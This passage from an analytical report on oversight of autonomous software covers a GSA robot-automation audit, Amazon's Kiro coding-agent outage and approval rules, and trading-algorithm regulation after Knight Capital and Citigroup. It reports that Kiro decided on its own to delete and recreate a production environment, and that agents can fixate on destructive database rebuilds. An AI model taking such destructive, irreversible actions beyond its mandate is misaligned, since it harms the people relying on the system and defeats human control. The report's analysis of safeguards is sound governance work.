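The staff had a reasonable argument. A weekly log review achieves nothing if the reviewers can't open the logs, and keeping it in the policy might lead senior managers to think somebody is checking. The auditors didn't demand that GSA restore every old rule. Their first recommendation was to assess the whole policy and make sure its monitoring worked. But they were right to object that GSA removed the checks before it had decided what should replace them.

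In their reply, GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer accepted all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. They maintained that the revised policy kept robots secure. They also wrote that GSA's controls made it technically impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed, and that a robot could not delete or overwrite data unless someone had programmed it to. The second assurance does not rule out mistaken deletions, because a programmer can write a faulty instruction and the robot will carry it out. The two officials did promise to require again that security plans cover robots.

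The audit is good evidence that GSA did not follow its own rules, but much weaker evidence about the danger of unattended robots. The auditors reported no case of a robot damaging records or leaking data, and they did not separate attended robots from unattended ones. They chose the 16 systems in their sample by judgement, so the results may not hold for all 21 systems that robots used.

The lesson for the manufacturer is narrow and concerns how to maintain a review rule. If it requires a review of any agent that loses its approval step, it should give the reviewers access to the agent's logs and settings, and have someone outside the finance team check each year that the reviews took place. If the finance team later finds the rule unworkable, it should have to explain what will replace the rule before it is removed. A senior security officer's signature may not be enough, since GSA had one.

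### What has happened since

Four of the seven recommendations were still open on 31 March 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026). They cover the assessment of the policy, the means of enforcing it, and two reviews of the security plans for systems that robots use. GSA had moved the deadline from July 2025 to August 2026.

GSA had claimed that its robots freed more than 240,000 working hours a year, but it had not checked the figure with the robots' users. In June 2026, GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* concluded that the agency had responded appropriately to the audit of these savings and needed to do nothing more.

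GSA's ambitions for automation have since grown. Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) reports that the agency wants to save and automate a million hours of work with AI and other automation. The 2023 robot policy allows AI in robots only by exception, which both the programme's security manager and the chief information security officer must approve. If much of the new work runs through the robot programme, these two officials could have many exception requests to review.

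### What carries over to AI agents

Agents that work unattended need much of the same administration as robots, including their own accounts, named owners, usable logs and a plan for removing access when they are retired. Speed is a problem with both. The Community of Practice warned that one robot might process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch, so a small error in its logic could create a lot of repair work. It recommended keeping human approval for particular categories of transaction and accepted that this would slow the process down, a compromise the manufacturer also makes with its payment limit.

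Experience with robots also showed that a company can lose the ability to do a job without them. The longer a robot does the work, the fewer employees remember how to do it. If the invoice agent fails after three years of paying suppliers on its own, the manufacturer may have no clerk who can take over.

These robots differ from agents mainly because they follow fixed scripts, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The Community of Practice considered the robots less risky than human users from a strict compliance standpoint, because they can do only what someone has programmed them to do. A GSA reviewer who watches the narrated video sees more or less what the robot will do every day. A video of an agent would show only one of many possible runs. Baselines are also less useful for agents, because an agent might read five files for one invoice and 60 for the next without anything being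 wrong.

Scripts and agents also fail differently. If an invoice arrives without a purchase order number, a script may stop or repeat the same mistake on every similar invoice. An agent may look for a likely match and pay against the wrong order, and the payment could look normal in the log. A person who approves each payment might catch that mistake, so removing approval from an agent deserves at least as much scrutiny as removing supervision from a robot.

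When GSA moved a robot to unattended operation, somebody had to create an account and install the robot on another platform. Security staff controlled both the account and the platform, so they would hear about the change. Clearing the manufacturer's approval box requires neither step, so security staff may never hear of it.

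## Amazon's coding agents and the return of approval

Amazon engineers could reportedly give a task to a coding agent that worked with the engineer's permissions, without telling anyone else. In December 2025, an outage followed one of these tasks, and Amazon began requiring a second person's review for access to production. Six months later, one of Amazon's security leaders argued publicly that people quickly become bad at approving what agents do.

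### The December 2025 outage

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, launched in July 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use to explore their AWS costs in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, meaning the set-up it runs on. The outage lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times made it public on 19 February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied largely on unnamed employees.

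Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company confirmed that AWS Cost Explorer had failed in one of its 39 regions, called the interruption brief without giving its length, and said no customer had inquired about it. It blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

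| | Unnamed employees and other sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error, through a misconfigured role |
| Supervision | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | By default, Kiro asks before taking any action |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as their operator | This engineer had broader permissions than expected |
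| Second person's approval | Normally needed, but not in this case | Mandatory for production access since the outage |
| Earlier outage involving AI | Yes, with an older tool, Amazon Q Developer | None that affected AWS |

There seems to have been a second incident in another part of Amazon, which makes the last row less contradictory than it looks. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. After the rebuttal, a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

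The rows on supervision and second approval concern two different safeguards. Kiro prompts the engineer running it for permission, while peer review requires approval from a colleague. Neither side has explained what happened to the prompt in December. The engineer may have switched it off, which would mean the approval step was removed, as it was in the invoice workflow in September. Or the engineer may have approved the deletion without taking in what it meant, in which case the approval step was there but failed.

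### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon maintains that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same fault. This is correct as far as access is concerned, because anyone whose role allows them to delete a production environment can do it with a typed command or an ordinary script. Older automation can also do far more damage than Kiro did. An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many customers' services offline, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company blamed a bug in its automation software.

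The claim is much weaker as a statement about likelihood. A script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that instruction, and an engineer with a fault to fix would probably hesitate before removing the whole system. Kiro reportedly came up with the deletion itself. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that people pause or escalate when something seems unusual, whereas agents may miss ambiguities that are evident to a person. It adds that excessive permissions are more dangerous with agents, which act faster and on a larger scale.

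Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but the company gave no figures for how often agents and people break things per change, so its statement is weak evidence.

The outage required both a role that allowed deletion and a decision to delete. Correcting the role's permissions would have prevented it whichever tool the engineer used, so Amazon was right to start there. But an engineer could also have prevented it by reading Kiro's plan and rejecting it, so Amazon goes too far in saying the outage had nothing to do with autonomy.

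### What could have triggered a review

Kiro's adoption was the most conventional trigger for a review. Amazon was rolling out a new tool across a large workforce, and employees told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. However, a reviewer at launch would have seen a product that asked permission before every action, and could reasonably have approved it.

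A review of permissions had a better chance of finding a fault beforehand. The engineer's role had more rights than Amazon expected, and a routine check might have found the excess without considering AI. That check could still have missed the larger problem, that the agent inherited all its operator's permissions. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, argues that if Amazon gave agents their operators' permissions by default, the result was not a misconfiguration. Amazon's account and the post's can both be true, since the role may have been too broad and the inheritance deliberate. An architecture board could have reviewed the inheritance once for all engineers and checked whether an agent using an engineer's identity could bypass the usual second approval.

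Letting Kiro act alone was the decision most directly tied to the damage, but no board could have reviewed it in time because an engineer probably made it in seconds, in the middle of a task. A company has to limit such choices in advance. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of controls for coding agents, now recommends giving the tools an agent uses their own narrow credentials instead of the developer's. It also advises against a Kiro setting that approves every tool call automatically.

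AWS has a more useful idea in its guidance for people who review the architecture of agent systems. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* discusses standing permission, where a person approves a type of action once and the agent may repeat it without asking. The person then exercises judgement when granting the permission instead of before each action. AWS therefore wants each grant to cover a specific command or resource, and wants companies to be able to audit and revoke it. It rules out blanket grants. Each grant has a date and an author, so a company can require a review whenever someone issues one. The manufacturer could treat the cleared approval box as a blanket grant covering every future payment, and therefore require a review.

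### The March outages and the disputed sign-off rule

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's retail website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon attributed the failure to a faulty software deployment. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend a normally optional operations meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" and named AI-assisted changes as one of several factors. According to the newspaper, Treadwell wrote in the same note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds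 that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop, according to documents that CNBC obtained.

Amazon responded on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions but did not specify which.

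This leaves it unclear whether the sign-off rule existed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* treats it as new, because Amazon had always had ordinary code review but no special requirement for AI output. Amazon's denial could mean Treadwell was restating an existing practice, or the company never put the rule into force. Either way, nobody has published results, so other companies can't cite Amazon as proof that senior sign-off works.

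The rule would also have been awkward to apply. In the incident that Amazon connects with AI, a person acted on bad advice, which may or may not count as an AI-assisted change. If Amazon is right that any tool can cause the same faults, a rule for AI-assisted changes alone makes little sense. Amazon's February requirement fits that argument better because it covers access to production regardless of the tool.

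### Reviewing a change and reviewing the arrangement

Peer review and architecture review would have caught different problems in December. A colleague reviewing Kiro's plan would have seen a proposal to delete and rebuild one environment and would probably have refused it, but the next engineer with the same role and agent would have needed another alert colleague. An architecture reviewer would have asked why the agent could delete a production environment at all, whose name would appear in the log, and how long a rebuild would take. The answers would have applied to every later task until someone changed the setup.

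Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. If the architecture enforced that restriction, an agent that uses an engineer's permissions couldn't run those commands either, and peer reviewers would have less to catch.

Amazon's phrase "mandatory peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague reviews each request for access or that a colleague reviews each change. The first is a permission check, which lets the agent make changes without further review once its engineer has access. The second is an approval step and requires a reviewer's attention for every change.

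Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, complains in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left them with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

Amazon reviewed the December outage under a long-standing procedure called Correction of Error, in which teams study incidents even when customers barely notice them. This is a good practice and seems to have produced the new safeguards, but it was the outage that triggered the review.

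### Amazon's case against routine approval

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, explained why the company is "not huge fans of human-in-the-loop". In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, Lyons (2026) reports Brandwine's view that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine compares them with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Amazon advises companies to use human approval sparingly, where they absolutely need it.

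Brandwine offered no measurements from Amazon, but Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands points to the same conclusion. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) notes that Amazon also has a commercial interest in this position. Amazon sells services for running agents, and customers will run fewer of them if a person has to approve every step.

Brandwine proposes replacing constant approval with what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee, and that employee remains responsible for the outcome. This would correct part of the arrangement employees described in February, in which an agent counted as an extension of its operator. It makes investigation easier and may make engineers more careful, but it doesn't stop a deletion in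 progress.

Brandwine also described a type of failure that closely resembles the reported events of December. An agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it, even without malicious input. Amazon got much better results by explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage than by simply prohibiting it. This is further evidence against the claim that the tool makes no difference, because explaining a rule to a script would not change its behavior. It is also in tension with AWS's published principles, in which the company calls for fixed controls outside the agent and warns against relying on instructions in a prompt. A company can use both, since an explanation may reduce the number of deletions the agent attempts and a narrow credential blocks the rest.

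Brandwine's argument is compatible with the peer-review rule if Amazon applies the rule only to a few serious actions. AWS gives its customers similar advice, recommending that they let agents read data freely, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and set stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Under that scheme, the manufacturer's agent would still need approval for its payments.

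AWS's security principles also describe how a company can decide when to give an agent more autonomy. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. If the recommendations and decisions match for long enough, the company can move that type of operation to after-the-fact review and perhaps later to full autonomy, though some limits should be permanent. The manufacturer could do this with its clerk's decisions from March to September, provided that the clerk was really reading the invoices. If the clerk approved everything by reflex, the record would show perfect agreement whether or not the agent was right.

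### An agent that mostly reads

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), published by the team that runs Kiro's own service, describes an agent with narrow permissions. The agent investigates alarms, works out what has broken and who is affected, and writes its findings on a ticket. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do next.

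Nobody approves the agent's queries when it investigates, but its access to AWS accounts is read-only. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data and that the rest "can be gated", which doesn't mean that all of them are. The percentage is a poor measure of safety, because about one call in 32 still does something other than read, and a single call may be enough to delete an environment. Read-only access is much better protection, because it would block a deletion however rarely the agent tried one.

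With the remaining calls, the agents can file tickets with other teams, and a shared tracker prevents them from filing duplicate reports of the same incident. They also correct documentation that misled them and draft new playbooks, which engineers review. These changes cannot take a service down directly, but they influence later investigations, and Somarouthu admits that the process for saving lessons has gone wrong.

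A read-only agent can still contribute to an outage by giving bad advice, as Amazon's account of the March wiki incident shows. The triage agent relies on similar internal documents, and the engineer reading its diagnosis may be half awake. Somarouthu's team reduces this risk by linking every claim to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check the evidence. It is unclear whether engineers do so at 2:46 in the morning, and Somarouthu gives no figures for how often they reject a diagnosis.

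The team also keeps the agent's model, tools and operating rules in plain files, which engineers review like code. A proposal to let the agent restart servers would normally appear as an edit for a colleague to examine, so peer review would cover the agent's setup as well as individual changes. The manufacturer could get the same benefit by moving its approval setting from a configuration screen to a file that nobody can change alone.

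Amazon still offers advance approval for agents that change customers' systems. AWS describes an operations agent that proposes the exact action, its target and the steps for undoing it, then waits for a person to approve.

### Fifty agents to an engineer

Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in late October 2026. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they now emphasise results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. In the memo behind the change, distinguished engineer Terk Terkowitz calls usage measures such as token counts (the amount of text a model processes) "deeply flawed", according to TechRadar's *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive*. *亚马逊：在 AI 时代考核一名工程师，应看业务价值而非 AI 使用量*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some teams had ranked themselves on such figures. Managers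 must now ask whether the 10% of teams that use AI most are delivering faster, and why the bottom 10% are not using it effectively.

This removes one incentive to let an agent work unwatched, since an engineer who checks each action will look slow on a usage chart. But Amazon still wants AI at the centre of engineering, and press accounts of the guidelines include no rule about when an agent may act without approval.

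Meanwhile, approving every action is becoming impossible. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says in Doerrfeld (2026), *One engineer, 50 agents*, that one engineer on the team may run as many as 50 agents at once. If each agent asked for permission every ten minutes, the engineer would face a request every 12 seconds. Kam's team gives more scrutiny to "one-way doors", Amazon's term for decisions that are hard to reverse, and lets easily reversed ones through quickly. Kam applies this distinction to product design, but it would also be a sensible way to decide which agent actions should wait for a person.

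The reviewer may be an agent too. In December 2026, AWS introduced Shared Kiro Crew, a workspace whose agents can take on recurring jobs such as code review under their own identity and budget, according to CIOL's *AWS Reinvents Software Engineering With Shared AI Workspaces and Advanced Bug Detection*. AWS advises that an agent should not review code it wrote, and that the reviewer should preferably use a different model, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. For now, AWS wants people to approve most code changes, though it expects some low-risk ones may eventually need no human approval. A company that copies Amazon's peer-review rule should therefore specify whether the peer must be human.

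## Trading algorithms that need sign-off before they run

Amazon chose to require a second reviewer after its December outage, but the law requires controls on software that trades on financial markets. US law makes brokers put automatic limits on that software, and EU law also requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise it before it runs. Both sets of rules address the kind of failure that hit Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. Its software sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million.

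### How Knight lost control

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. For each customer order (a "parent"), Knight's SMARS software automatically sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had traded the full amount.

The causes went back nine years:

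1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. To activate it, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg.
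4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept trading after it had filled each order. It made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

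Between about 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw on a monitoring screen that huge positions were building up, but the screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

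### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, which is roughly what the manufacturer's invoice agent pays out in a month. The rate is only an average because the final loss depended on what the unwanted shares turned out to be worth. At that rate, five minutes spent looking for the cause would have cost about $51 million. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, equal to about 70 seconds of losses, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

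An approval step would not have helped much. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the 212 parent orders, because customers had placed them, and checking the trades instead would have meant reviewing almost 1,500 a second.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, reaching about $6.65 billion, so an enforced limit would have taken effect almost immediately.

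A second technician would have had several days to find the missed server, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. This supports review before software acts alone, but not every kind of review. The new code worked, so an architecture board would probably have approved it, and correctly, unless somebody had asked what else the reused flag could activate.

### The US rule and the chief executive's signature

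The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. The rule, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers with access to an exchange to block certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would put a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own direct control. The rule does not require anyone to approve a particular algorithm.

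The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, instead of certifying that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had already signed a report with a similar drafting error, and the chief executive didn't notice the mistake.

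The reviews behind the certificate were a bigger problem than its wording. Knight's compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so even a correctly worded certificate would have given false assurance. An annual certificate signed in March also could not have covered an installation in July.

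Knight had missed an earlier opportunity for a wider review. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems might also send mistaken orders.

### Authorisation under EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, regulates the software more directly. The UK has kept its own version (FCA, *MiFID RTS 6*). The rules cover investment firms that use algorithmic trading, where a computer determines at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity.

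A person designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The regulation does not require a committee. The firm must first test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. The tests should establish that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets and that the firm can switch it off. Other tests check that it communicates properly with the exchange.

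The next step is controlled deployment, for which the firm sets limits in advance on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades and markets it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The regulation calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this point, even if the algorithm has already worked well in another market. Unlike the manufacturer's agent in its second stage, the algorithm can act alone from the first day, but only on a small scale. This lets the firm learn how it behaves without approval, which no one could fully learn from six months of approved payments.

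Other limits apply while the algorithm runs. The firm must automatically block orders that are too large or too far from a set price. It must also have an execution throttle, which disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. This works like an approval step that applies only after the software has repeated the same action too many times. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Knight's losses averaged about $850,000 every five seconds.

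The firm also needs a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. It cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought before someone used the kill function.

Once a year, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, its approval process and its emergency arrangements. The risk management team writes a validation report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

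### Does removing a person trigger authorisation?

EU law comes closer than TOGAF or ITIL to requiring a review when a person is removed from a process. The authorisation requirement applies only to algorithms that lead to order execution. The regulation's introductory text exempts algorithms from testing if they only make investment decisions and people execute the orders by hand. A firm that connects such an algorithm to an exchange therefore needs authorisation. By analogy, the invoice agent would need authorisation once it could submit payments itself, but not while the clerk typed in each one.

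A trader's approval would not exempt a system from the EU's algorithmic trading rules. Some firms may argue that their trading isn't algorithmic because a trader authorises the orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, rejects this argument in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) because a computer has still determined details of the order. According to DAS INVESTMENT's *Algo-Trading*, fund companies had commonly used a single click, which might release a large number of orders, to stay outside the rules.

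If the manufacturer followed ESMA's approach, it would review the agent in March as though the clerk were not there. The reviewer could no longer excuse a weak check for duplicate invoices on the grounds that the clerk would catch the errors. The disadvantage is cost, as DAS INVESTMENT expects ordinary asset managers that automatically rebalance portfolios to need more testing, documentation and reporting. Firms may also have less reason to keep an approval step if it brings them no regulatory relief.

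A firm that later removes the click needs fresh authorisation only if the change is a "substantial update". The regulation does not define the term, but ESMA defines it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, new markets, different risk thresholds, a replacement data supplier and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA does not list removing a trader's approval, but it does not present the list as complete, and the change would almost certainly affect the risk profile. Raising the invoice agent's payment limit from $500 to $20,000 would be an even clearer case because it changes a risk threshold.

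ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, much like autonomy creep in the invoice workflow.

In practice, the firm decides which updates are substantial, and ESMA's briefing is not binding. The person who authorises substantial updates can act only on those that somebody else has recognised as substantial. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found two remedies in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Some firms require a senior manager to approve every change. Others look back for changes that staff should have classified as material but didn't. A manager who has to approve many changes a day may soon approve them without reading them, so the second remedy seems better for a company that changes its software that often.

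RTS 6 also requires a record of each material change to trading software, showing what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The manufacturer could keep the same four facts about its approval box at almost no cost.

### A trader who clicked OK

ESMA began examining firms' automatic limits after a flash crash on 2 May 2022 (ESMA, 2024). Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes that morning. The fall coincided with a mistake at Citigroup's London broker, where a person approved an order thousands of times too large.

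The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. A pop-up displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Automatic blocks that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion of the basket. A second pop-up then showed the remaining $196 billion or so, and the trader clicked "OK".

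Other automatic controls suspended most of the rest, and the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day. The trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes after entering them, when the algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss. The slow selling gave a person time to intervene, as a hold on the manufacturer's payments would.

One monitoring team was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate the alerts. Another sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The London desk had no firm limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013.

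The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other UK regulator, adds that Citigroup tested each system separately and did not test how an order moved through several of them. The authority had repeatedly warned the firm about weak trading controls since 2018, and Citigroup's own auditors had also identified weaknesses. Despite the rules and these warnings, Citigroup had not installed the missing limit in London. The two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total.

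### How well firms comply

Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms in ESMA's exercise had built automatic limits into their trading, but that their implementation and governance often differed and were not always robust. In its later briefing, ESMA clarified that a limit does not count as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. It also told firms to check the combined size of child orders against the parent order, the check that SMARS lacked.

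The FCA reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had documented procedures for deployment and a clear definition of a material change, and their self-assessments were better than in a 2018 review. Firms introduced algorithms slowly, starting with small live trades that staff examined closely. Many reviewed an established algorithm as if it were new when they took it into a new market.

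Some firms, however, had outdated policies or no written definition of a material change, and some gave their boards no information about deployments. At some firms, compliance staff understood too little about the algorithms to challenge them effectively. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for formal attestations of progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

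The FCA's review has no section on AI. ESMA notes that the EU trading rules do not specifically address it either, but recommends that supervisors check how firms cover AI in their annual validation. It also recommends that firms be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, and that they consider AI-generated trading signals when setting automatic limits. These recommendations sensibly fit AI into an existing process, but an agent that chooses its own steps may pass the required tests and still act differently the next day.

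Financial regulators have begun giving separate advice on agents. In November 2026, The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reported that the FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their AI systems have, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, suggests tracking agents' actions and restricting their system access, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Most agents in finance may not yet need rules like those for trading algorithms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed a full UK survey had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions.

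### What other companies could borrow

Trading suits this kind of regulation unusually well because losses appear in dollars within minutes, the software mainly places, changes and cancels orders, and a regulator can demand to see the paperwork. The invoice workflow shares the first two advantages to some extent, though a wrong payment may go unnoticed until a supplier complains. Many office workflows have none of these advantages. An agent that answers customer complaints could give bad advice for weeks before anyone connects it with lost business.

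| Trading control | Invoice agent | Complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| Named person authorises launch and substantial updates | Easy to copy | Easy to copy |
| Low limits at first | Few suppliers and a small daily total | Few customers, but one bad reply could still be serious |
| Throttle on repeated actions | Stops after several similar payments to one supplier | Hard to set, because many good replies are similar |
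| Kill function | Cancels payments the bank has not yet sent | Useful only if replies wait in a queue |
| Test at twice peak volume | Shows whether the systems can cope | Reveals little about the quality of replies |

The authorisation requirement is the easiest to transfer because it does not depend on measuring losses. A company could require one named person to agree before any agent stops waiting for approval, without sending every case to an architecture board. It could use ESMA's definition so that changed settings count as well as changed code. Controlled deployment is also worth copying wherever the company can count or cap an agent's actions.

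Real-time monitoring by two independent teams would be excessive for most companies. The manufacturer's clerk spends about half an hour a day approving invoices, at ten seconds each, so employing people to watch the agent continuously would cost far more than the company saves by removing the approval step. Automatic limits at the bank would be cheaper and, judging by Knight and Citigroup, more reliable.

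The evidence for sign-off is weaker than the evidence for limits. The ESMA and FCA findings describe how firms follow the rules but include no figures on whether firms with stricter authorisation have fewer incidents. At Knight, checking the installation would have mattered more than approving the design. At Citigroup, the immediate cause was a typing error, which no review of the algorithm would have prevented. A review of the whole route from the trader's screen to the exchange might have revealed the missing limit.

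## Laws that apply when no human takes the decision

The EU's trading rules apply to an algorithm whether or not a trader approves its orders, but privacy law often depends on whether a person takes the decision. A company that removes an approval step can therefore bring a system under new legal duties even if its software stays the same.

Hiring illustrates these laws better than the invoice workflow, which mostly pays other companies. Suppose the manufacturer also has an agent that screens job applications. In the spring, a recruiter approves each rejection before the agent sends it. In the autumn, the agent starts sending rejections without approval.

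### Canada's rules for its own government

Canada has some of the most detailed rules, but they bind federal departments, not companies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit or hire an applicant.

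The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers both full automation and partial automation, where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by keeping an approval step. A tool that filters résumés is one of the guide's examples. A live pilot also counts as production if its results contribute to decisions about real people, so the department must complete its assessment before the pilot starts.

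The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments complete at the start of the design phase and again before production, then publish the second version. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score determines which of four impact levels applies to the system. The table combines the current score ranges with the requirements in the directive's 2023 text.

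| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Human role | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | None | None required | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | None required | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

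The experts can be academics, officials from another institution or paid contractors. The department must publish their review, or a summary of it, before the system goes into production.

Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The earlier proposals, in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at the top two impact levels and added approval by an assistant deputy minister at the bottom two. They also included a requirement for departments to record each time an officer overrides the system. The current assessment tool still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

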